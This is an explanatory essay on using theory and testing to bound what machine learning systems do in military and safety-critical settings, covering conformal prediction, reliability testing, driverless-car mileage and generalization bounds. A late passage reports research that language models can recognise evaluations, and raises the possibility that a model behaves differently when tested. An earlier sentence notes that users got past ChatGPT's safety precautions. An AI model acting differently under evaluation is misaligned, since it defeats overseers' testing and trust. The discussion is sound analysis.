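# Can theory bound what machine learning systems do and set guardrails for high-stakes use?

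## What does it mean to bound what a learned system can do?

AI Forward is an initiative of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the United States military. It began in 2023 with two summer workshops, and when DARPA (2023) invited applications for them, it asked how to build machine learning systems "that people can trust". The agency named three areas of research as essential. AI engineering aims to build systems that work as intended outside the laboratory, human-AI teaming aims to build machines that people can work with fluently, and the third area is foundational theory. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists three goals for theory: to "understand the art of the possible", to "bound the limits of particular system instantiations" and to "inform guardrails" in difficult domains such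 as national security. In other words, theory should establish what any system of a given kind could ever do, what one finished system can and cannot do, and what restrictions on its use should follow. A bound here is a proved upper or lower limit on a quantity, such as the share of cases that a system gets wrong.

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office behind the initiative, explained the practical reason for wanting this in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* (2023). He said that systems such as ChatGPT lacked the reliability that the military needs for life-or-death decisions, and that developers were building them by trial and error. He compared this to putting up a bridge, driving trucks over it, and building it differently if it falls down. Bridge engineers stopped working that way long ago. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse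 and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The analogy makes the prospects for AI look somewhat better than they are, because a bridge engineer knows the load and the span in advance, while nobody can list everything that a drone's camera will see.

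Kathleen Fisher, who directed the same office, gave a more basic reason in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023): researchers struggle to understand why AI works in some cases. About 200 people attended the workshops and narrowed some 800 ideas to 35. The most popular themes Fisher listed concerned human intent, social values and attacks on those values. Better evaluation also recurred, but proofs about the limits of systems were not among these themes. DARPA has since funded theory through other programs, including AIQ and CLARA. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) describes AIQ as a search for mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can do. CLARA joins machine learning to automated logical reasoning, as Daigle reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) states that today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance,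 and that private industry neglects such problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

### Behaviour that comes from data

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. For example, an image classifier that flags vehicles in drone footage receives each image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its network multiplies these numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce a single score for "vehicle". During training, people supply images with the correct answers attached. A formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from those answers, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025)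 puts the number of parameters in the millions or billions, and notes that even a network with no loss on its training images may err on the next image it receives.

The programmer of a system that flags vehicles never writes down what a vehicle looks like. The code contains instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same code with different parameters would flag cats. Reading the parameters doesn't help much more. They are all visible, but the National Academies consider it impossible at present to inspect a large network's internals for errors and gaps in its coverage, and DARPA says methods for interpreting models do not currently scale.

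Testing every input isn't feasible either. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. To learn how the classifier will behave, we have to test a sample and generalize from it, or prove something about the network mathematically.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a stated property, for stated inputs, under stated assumptions, with certainty or with a stated probability. For example, a guarantee for the vehicle classifier might be that it is wrong at most 5 percent of the time on daylight images of desert from this camera, provided that the images in use arise in the same way as the test images. In symbols, the guarantee is Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ 0.05, where f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, y is the correct answer, and x and y are drawn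 from D, the distribution that describes how often each sort of image and correct answer occur together.

Computer scientists who verify hardware and software divide the problem in much the same way. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no to whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, and a "yes" sometimes comes with a certificate, a proof that others can check. The environment model contains both the inputs and the assumptions, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that it is written out to make those assumptions explicit.

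The property to be guaranteed is hard to pin down. "Wrong at most 5 percent of the time" counts missed vehicles and false alarms alike, while a program that flags every image satisfies "misses at most 1 percent of vehicles". A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The classifier's real task has no specification, because nobody can define "contains a vehicle" in terms of pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for such perception components "extremely difficult, if not impossible". One response is to use a weaker property, such as that the answer stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than 1 percent. This is precise enough to prove, but a classifier can satisfy it and still be consistently wrong. Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the whole machine. For example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from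 every object, which can be stated without referring to recognition. The drone's equivalent might be that the aircraft releases no weapon until an officer has confirmed the target.

The strength of the claim depends on which inputs it covers. Widening "daylight images of desert" to "all images" leaves the 5 percent figure unsupported and very likely false. Narrowing the inputs is often the easiest way to get a stronger guarantee.

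The assumptions behind a guarantee can fail even when the system itself has not changed. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it meets in use. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. The program did well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. With another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 percent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the drop. The National Academies say that statistical guarantees for learned models make assumptions "that are violated in practice". Dalrymple and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a million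 safe miles may support a low failure rate for a self-driving car, but only until human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. In war, the other side has strong reason to cause such a shift on purpose.

Bounds also differ in how certain they are. Dalrymple and colleagues count several forms as guarantees, from a formal proof that covers all inputs to an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. A bound based on tests involves two probabilities. The first is the 5 percent error rate, and the second is the chance that the test images happened to be easy and the true rate is higher. A formal proof has no such sampling risk, but it holds only relative to a model of the world. If that model leaves out snow, the proof doesn't cover snowy conditions.

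### Claims that are easy to confuse

A limit can apply to every model of a given kind or only to one trained model. As an example of the first, suppose a tenth of the images show a tarpaulin that is equally likely to cover a truck or a wooden decoy, and the two look identical from the air. Any classifier that uses only the image will be wrong on half of these on average, so its overall error rate cannot fall below 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 percent. More training data or a larger network won't lower this limit; only a different sensor or another source of information can.

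Project Maven is the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that were good enough in the desert dropped to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green, and later failed to recognise tanks and objects in snow in Ukraine. The scores began to recover after the vendors retrained the algorithms on fresh satellite images, so the failure came from the algorithms' particular parameters rather than a limit on all classifiers. A buyer who confuses the two might give up on a task that retraining would fix, or pay for years of retraining to detect something no classifier could, such as an object hidden under a tarpaulin.

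An average-case claim can also be true of a system when a worst-case claim is false. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every image with snow and on 1 percent of the rest, and that snow appears in 4 percent of images. Its average error is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01, just under 5 percent, so the guarantee above would hold. If the same classifier is used where 60 percent of images contain snow, its error rises to about 60 percent. A worst-case claim would cover every permitted image, including those with snow, so it would be false even before the move.

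The National Academies report that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also show a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, labelled an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice. Such images hardly ever arise by chance, so they barely affect the average error rate. But an opponent can search for them, so an average-case bound is less useful to an army than to a photo-sorting service.

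A bound on what a system can do is also different from a bound on what it will do. If no software connects the vehicle classifier to a weapon, no image can make it fire one. That limit comes from the system's design, so establishing it doesn't require understanding the parameters. But how often the classifier will flag a school bus as a troop carrier depends on the parameters and the images it receives.

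The difference between observing what a system does and bounding what it can do matters more for general-purpose models, the large models trained on broad data for many tasks, because their possible outputs vary so much. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users got around its safety precautions within a day. The tests had shown how the model responded to the testers' questions but had not bounded what it could do. Showing that a system can do something also doesn't show that it always will, since a classifier that once identified a camouflaged truck may still miss the next one.

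### From a bound to a guardrail

The safety standards the National Academies cite expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion, and the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot bring a 5 percent rate down that far. The rest of the reduction has to come from something outside the classifier. A guardrail is any restriction on a system's inputs, outputs, actions or permitted uses meant to prevent harm.

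Suppose theory showed that the classifier's error is at most 3 percent over desert in daylight and at most 40 percent over forest, but gave no bound for snow. Suppose also that the commander will accept an error of up to 5 percent. Over desert in daylight, the classifier's flags could then go straight onto the map. Over forest, an analyst would have to examine each image first, and in snow the classifier would not be used. Theory cannot set the 5 percent limit, because people must decide how much risk to tolerate. The National Academies point out that this tolerance differs between a commercial and a military use of the same aircraft.

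Conditions like "desert, daylight" define a system's operating domain, the set of conditions in which people may use it. Car makers already use operating domains, for instance when they limit automated driving to dry freeways in the daytime. The guarantee's assumptions then become limits on the system's use. Seshia and colleagues propose that the system check during operation whether its assumptions still hold, which is easy for the hour, the location and the camera angle. But a statistical bound depends mainly on the assumption that new images resemble the old ones, and no instrument can measure that directly. A new type of decoy in the desert at noon would fall within the operating domain even though the evidence for the bound doesn't cover it. The classifier's own confidence can't be relied on to signal the problem either, as the Air Force's missile program showed.

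Some American planners have considered a fence of this sort at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the argument that imperfect recognition algorithms might be acceptable inside a declared box of ocean, once civilian ships have had time to leave, though not in a city. The box weakens the property the algorithm must establish, from "this is an enemy destroyer" to "something is there", without making the algorithm more accurate. The system then relies on the assumption that everything in the box is hostile. Whether that is a good trade depends on where civilian ships and one's own vessels are, which no theorem about the classifier could establish.

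Leaving the decision to a person also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the system's. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. As a rough illustration, if a false identification gets through only when both are wrong, and their errors are independent, the rate is 0.40 × 0.16, or 6.4 percent. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, repeats an officer's account of going rapidly through the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the officer accepts everything, the human check is no longer independent and the rate returns to 40 percent.

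## What can test results guarantee about cases that were not tested?

Suppose the drone's vehicle classifier gets all 3,000 of its test images right. It could still make mistakes on other images, because 3,000 is a tiny sample of what the camera will see. But a classifier that erred often would be unlikely to classify 3,000 images without a mistake, so the test puts an upper limit on its error rate.

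If the classifier gets all n test images right, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, provided the test images are independent draws from the distribution of images the camera will capture in use. For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1 percent. To derive it, let p be the share of images in that distribution that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier gets each test image right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

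The 95 percent describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this classifier is good. Suppose a procurement office tests 1,000 classifiers that all err slightly more than once in a thousand images. Almost 50 of them will pass by luck, and the claim will be false for every one that passes. How far to trust a pass therefore depends partly on how good the candidates were before testing.

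One failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developers then retrain the classifier to remove the mistake, the count strictly starts again from zero, because the new parameters make it a different program. The limit also holds only if the tests are independent. Three thousand frames from one flight along one road show much the same scene, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 tests.

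### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The same formula applies to hours of operation. Safety standards expect critical aircraft systems to fail less than once per billion hours. To support a claim that a system meets this level, it must run for three billion hours without failing. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways people hoped to avoid this. One was to extrapolate from debugging records. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The line reached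 the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. (This figure matches the one above by coincidence.) They also had no evidence that the line stays straight at such low failure rates.

Another hope was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testing can't show that better programs fail independently either. Versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in ten million hours. That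 is about a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Networks trained on the same images have an obvious reason to share mistakes, so assuming independence is at least as risky for them.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception. A system that receives one input a day, but that testers can run ten times a second, could reach their target in 1.3 years. A data centre can also run many copies of a classifier much faster than real time, but somebody must still determine whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli point out. The bottleneck for our classifier would be getting three billion independent, realistic images with trustworthy labels, which I doubt any army has.

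They conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on showing by experiment that software meets it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Engineers may still be able to build very reliable software, but according to both arguments they could not confirm its reliability by testing alone.

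### The mileage of driverless cars

Human drivers set a much lower safety standard than aircraft do, so the testing needed to show that self-driving cars meet it is closer to what a company can carry out. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

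Real cars will be in fatal crashes, and buyers will want to know whether a car drives better than a human, so the report also calculates how many miles of driving are needed to detect an improvement. The second row of the table gives the mileage needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if the cars really are 20 percent safer than human drivers.

| What the miles should show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
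|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20 percent safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For cars that are only 5 percent safer, the test mileage needed to show a difference in death rates rises to 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such comparisons rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for failure-free runs.

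Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive these distances before releasing the cars to the public, and nobody has. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, instead built up its mileage while carrying passengers, and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but the miles were not free of deaths. Federal reports for the year to May 2026 include a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If this were the only death in all those miles, the upper limit would be 4.7 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the human rate of 1.09, even though the observed rate would be far below it. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité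 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) also notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

For less extreme harms the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same cities. That is about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced 58. Even the upper limit on the rate, given a count of three, is about 0.03 per million miles. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less frequent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used reports of individual crashes to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68 percent fewer of these than for human drivers.

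The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute's study covered about 50 million miles and 64 crashes, with results ranging from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person, so some of the gap in injuries may not be due to safer driving.

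These results also describe past driving. Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, as saying that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo has changed its software and its territory over the years, so the 271 million miles come from many different systems. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) reports Waymo's caution that it hardly ever snows where its cars drive. The record therefore provides very little evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowy city.

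### A guarantee attached to each answer

Failure counts produce one number for a whole system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, uses test data to give each new case a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose our classifier now labels vehicles by type and gives each possible label a probability, and we want the set to omit the right label at most 5 percent of the time.

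1. We set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, we compute a score that is high when the classifier did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that it gave to the correct label. If it gave "truck" a probability of 0.9 and the image shows a truck, the score is 0.1.
3. We sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose it is 0.82.
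4. For a new image, we keep every label whose score would be at most 0.82, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.18. If the classifier gives "bus" 0.55, "truck" 0.30 and "tank" 0.10, the set is bus or truck.

To see why this works, suppose we also knew the new image's correct label and could compute its score, giving us 1,000 scores in all. If the new image arose in the same way as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). The set misses the correct label only when the new score is above the 950th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the top 50 places. The probability of that is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent.

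The argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. This is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the images are distributed, so it holds for a network with a billion parameters and even for a program that assigns probabilities at random.

The guarantee holds for any model, but its usefulness depends on how good the model is, because a bad model needs larger sets to meet it. The random program would have to list almost all the labels almost every time, and an analyst learns very little from being told that an object is a bus, a truck, a tank or a barn.

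The 5 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one set of 999 images, the true share of prediction sets that contain the right label will typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 percent. More calibration images narrow this margin.

Conformal prediction also needs many cases to guarantee a very low error rate. It needs at least 999 calibration cases for an error target of one in a thousand, and 999,999,999 for one in a billion. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the only valid set is the one containing every label. Butler and Finelli described the same limit in a different form. Bounds computed from the training data would not require setting labelled cases aside, but they rest on a different kind of argument.

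### Making a language model withhold claims

Many failures are a matter of degree, as when a classifier finds nine of the ten trucks in an image. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to any loss that has a maximum and never grows when the system becomes more cautious. The procedure picks the least cautious setting at which the losses on the calibration cases, plus one maximal loss for the unseen case, average no more than the target. With 999 cases, a maximal loss of 1 and a target of 5 percent, the calibration losses can total at most 49, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

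The proof works because adding the extra loss means assuming the new case is the worst possible. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as the one we would have picked after seeing all 1,000 cases. That second setting would keep the average loss over the 1,000 cases at or below 5 percent, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 49 misses among 999 cases, which again gives the 950th smallest score.

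A general-purpose language model can phrase an acceptable answer in too many ways to list them all. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that instead removes the claims with the lowest confidence scores. The method splits an answer into separate claims and scores each one, for instance by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the claim appears. People check the claims in a set of calibration answers. The method then raises the score a claim needs to be kept until only the permitted share of those answers still contains a false claim, and applies the same cutoff to new answers. Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of answers were free of false claims while keeping most of what the model had written.

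Claims in an argument depend on one another, but the original method does not account for this. It may delete the third line of a proof and keep the fourth, which depends on it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* by mapping which claims depend on which and keeping a claim only together with its support. On mathematical problems, they achieved a 90 percent guarantee under this stricter standard while keeping at least 80 percent of the claims.

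These results are useful for a research assistant but not nearly strong enough for life-or-death decisions, because a 90 percent guarantee still allows one answer in ten to contain an error. The filter can also meet any target by returning nothing. "False" here means whatever the people who checked the calibration answers marked as false, so any mistakes they made affect the guarantee.

### What breaks these guarantees

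Every guarantee in this section assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the tested ones. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat the drone easily. Testing on the old track, however many laps it included, could not have put a limit on the drone's failures on the new one.

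A conformal guarantee fails in the same way as the classifier's average error rate did when snow became more common. Suppose again that 4 percent of images contain snow, and that the prediction sets include the right label for 70 percent of snowy images and 96 percent of the others. Overall, they include it for 95 percent of images. If 60 percent of images contain snow, that overall rate falls to about 80 percent.

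If we know how the mix has changed, we can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by how common its kind is in the new setting relative to the old one. Here each snowy image would count 15 times (0.60/0.04), and each of the others about 0.4 times (0.40/0.96). This restores the 95 percent but makes the threshold much less certain, because about 40 snowy images carry 60 percent of the weight. The 999 cases give about as much information as 110 equally weighted ones would.

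Weighting has stricter limits than its need for more data. If the calibration set has no snowy images, there are none to weight. The correction also assumes that only the mix of images has changed, so that a truck in snow looks the same in both places. If the enemy starts painting trucks white, the weights will be wrong and nothing in the calculation will show it.

An opponent who chooses the cases does more damage than changes in the weather. By the formula at the start of this section, if a system fails on one input in a thousand, someone who tries 3,000 random inputs has a 95 percent chance of finding a failure, and real attackers search much more cleverly than that.

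Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a weaker guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an enemy. Their method adjusts the threshold after each case. For a 5 percent target, a miss moves the threshold 19 times as far toward larger sets as a success moves it toward smaller ones. These movements can balance only if there is one miss for every 19 successes, so over a long run the share of misses settles at 5 percent. But the method needs the right answer soon after each case, which is realistic for tomorrow's electricity demand and much less so for a strike on a building. It also controls only the long-run share of misses, and an opponent might arrange for them to fall on the cases that matter most.

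The system itself can also cause the difference between test and use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected the test and switched on the full exhaust controls, which it limited on the road. Engineers programmed that behaviour, but a language model might learn something similar in training. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. But if it does, 3,000 tests without a failure limit only how often it fails when it takes the situation to be a test, and even a million more tests of the same kind would not limit how often it fails in real use. Testers would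 need cases that the model cannot tell from real use, or records of real use.

### Why no such guarantee covers each individual case

Even without a shift, a guarantee about the average error rate allows errors to be concentrated in one group, as they were with the snowy images. In a medical system, that group might be patients with a rare condition, whose error rate could be well above the average.

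The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. For a 5 percent target and 40 snowy calibration images, the threshold for snow is the 39th smallest of their scores, and the argument from ranks holds within that group. At the same target, any group with at least 19 calibration cases gives a usable threshold. But someone has to define the groups in advance, and each group needs its own data. As the groups get narrower (snow, at dusk, over forest, with this camera), they eventually have too few cases for calibration.

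Ideally, we would have a 95 percent guarantee for this particular image. Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, proved that no method can provide a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the distribution. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions, such as the distance to a target, from inputs that vary continuously. Any method that guarantees 95 percent coverage at essentially every individual input, for every possible distribution, must give intervals of unlimited average length.

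Any input has a region around it so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from inside it. The true distances in that region could be anything, and the data would look the same. A method guaranteed to be right there under every distribution therefore has to allow for every possible distance. Since this is true of any input, the method has to do this everywhere. More data shrink the region but never remove it, and a better network doesn't help, because the theorem covers all methods.

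We can escape the theorem by making an assumption, such as that similar images have similar answers. This is often reasonable, but it is false in exactly the cases where a tiny change to an image makes a system label a school bus an ostrich. We can also settle for a weaker guarantee, such as an error rate of at most 5 percent in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of cases, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate at or below 0.05 percent. Then, even if all the errors fall in a single group of that size, its error rate is at most 5 percent. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, proved that without further assumptions no method can do much better. The crude method needs at least 1,999 calibration cases, whereas 19 would be enough for a 5 percent limit on the average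 error rate, and its prediction sets are so large that an analyst may have little use for them.

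## Do generalization bounds say anything useful about large neural networks?

A perfect score on training images is much weaker evidence that a vehicle classifier works than a perfect score on test images, because training adjusted the classifier's parameters to fit the training images. Suppose the procurement office in the last section tests its 1,000 classifiers and keeps the one with the best score. Some of that score is luck, and the more classifiers the office tests, the more luck is likely to have raised the best score. Training searches through far more candidates. A generalization bound adds a penalty for the size of the search to a model's error on the training cases, which gives an upper limit on its error on new cases.

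### The penalty for choosing among many models

The simplest such bound extends the 3/n formula for failure-free tests. A single model with a true error rate of p classifies n independent images without error with probability at most e^(−pn). With N models to choose from, the chance that at least one model with an error rate above p classifies them all correctly is at most N × e^(−pn). Setting this bound to 5 percent gives p = (ln N + 3)/n, which is 3/n for one model and 9.9/n for 1,000 models.

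Most models make some mistakes on their training data, so the standard bound allows for them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, prove it in a few lines. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N models satisfy

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of training examples, which must be drawn independently from the same distribution as new cases. N is the number of models that training could produce, counted before anyone looks at the data, and δ is the accepted risk that the examples are misleading. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of one fixed model exceeds its observed error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Multiplying this probability by N, setting the result equal to δ and solving for t gives the penalty. The bound holds for all N models at once, so it holds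 for whichever one training produces.

With a million training images and δ at 5 percent, the penalty for a single model is 0.12 percentage points. Choosing among a billion models raises it to only 0.34 points, because the penalty depends on N only through its logarithm. But a network with 50 million parameters of 32 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits to describe, so there are 2^1,600,000,000 such networks. The logarithm is then about 1.1 billion, and the penalty is about 2,350 percentage points. The bound is vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent anyway. If training could only produce networks that fit into 100,000 bits, the penalty would be 19 percentage points.

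The penalty therefore depends on the number of bits per training example. It drops under 100 percentage points when there are fewer than about 2.9 bits per example. To reduce it to 5 points with a million images, the whole network has to fit into about 7,200 bits, the size of a 900-character text file.

Setting aside 10,000 of the images as a test set would bound the true error at 1.2 percentage points above the test error, however large the network is. A bound computed from the training data is rarely as tight, but it leaves all the data for training and might explain why networks do well on new cases at all.

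### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people doubt that any such explanation is possible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Suppose a classifier gives one of two labels to an image outside its training set. For every labelling of all possible images that makes the classifier right about this image, there is another that differs only on this image and makes it wrong. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learning method, including a deep network, therefore classifies half of the unseen images correctly, the same as random guessing.

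This average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings look random. In most of them, two photographs of the same truck taken a second apart have unrelated labels. Real labels are much more regular, and networks seem to favour regular patterns. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. The theorem means that nobody can promise, before seeing any data, that a method will do well, but they may still find that a compact model fits the data once they have it.

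The bound is consistent with the theorem. Describing a network that has memorised a million random yes-or-no labels takes about a million bits, which gives a penalty of 59 percentage points. The network makes no training mistakes, so the bound on its error is 59 percent. Its true error is 50 percent, so the bound is correct but useless. A low bound requires both few training mistakes and a short description, and a network can't have both when the labels are random.

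### Networks that fit random labels

In an experiment cited by Lotfi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels on training photographs with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels, even though these contained no pattern that could help with new images. The same network design can therefore have almost no training error and be either excellent or worthless on new data. A bound that depends only on the design and the training error must also hold when the network is worthless, so it can't be low when the network is excellent.

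Older theory measured a design by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way, or by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well they can fit random labels. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds these measures give for modern networks largely to their immense number of parameters.

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between observed and true error for a whole set of models at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) built an example in which such a bound is nearly useless even if the set includes only the networks that training actually reaches on real data. Their networks learned to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, and made few mistakes on new points. Yet for each trained network they could construct another data set, just as likely to arise as the real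 one, on which that network got nearly everything wrong. The bound must hold for that network on that data set too, so it has to allow a gap of nearly 100 percent, even though every network in the set has a low true error.

The example is artificial and shows only that such bounds can fail. The formula with ln N also covers a whole set of models at once, but it is more useful if the penalty can differ between models.

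### Smaller penalties for shorter descriptions

The standard bound gives each of the N models an equal share of the accepted risk, δ/N. We can instead divide the risk unequally by giving each model h a probability P(h), called its prior, and allowing the bound to fail for that model with probability P(h) × δ. The total risk is still at most δ, and ln N in the formula becomes ln(1/P(h)). A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but doesn't invalidate it, as long as we fix the prior before seeing the training data.

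A compression bound uses a prior that gives more probability to networks that compress to shorter files. We fix a file format in advance and give a network that compresses to C bits a probability of roughly 2^(−C). Its penalty then depends on C rather than on how many larger networks the format could describe. If our 50-million-parameter network compresses to 100,000 bits after training, its penalty is about 19 points.

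PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a spread of networks, Q, instead of a single one. In one common version, the penalty is √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n), where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from the prior, P. If a parameter can take any value between 0.2 and 0.4 without harming the predictions, nobody needs to specify it to ten decimal places, which lowers the penalty. The bound applies to the average error of a system that draws new parameters from Q for each prediction, which isn't how people normally use a network.

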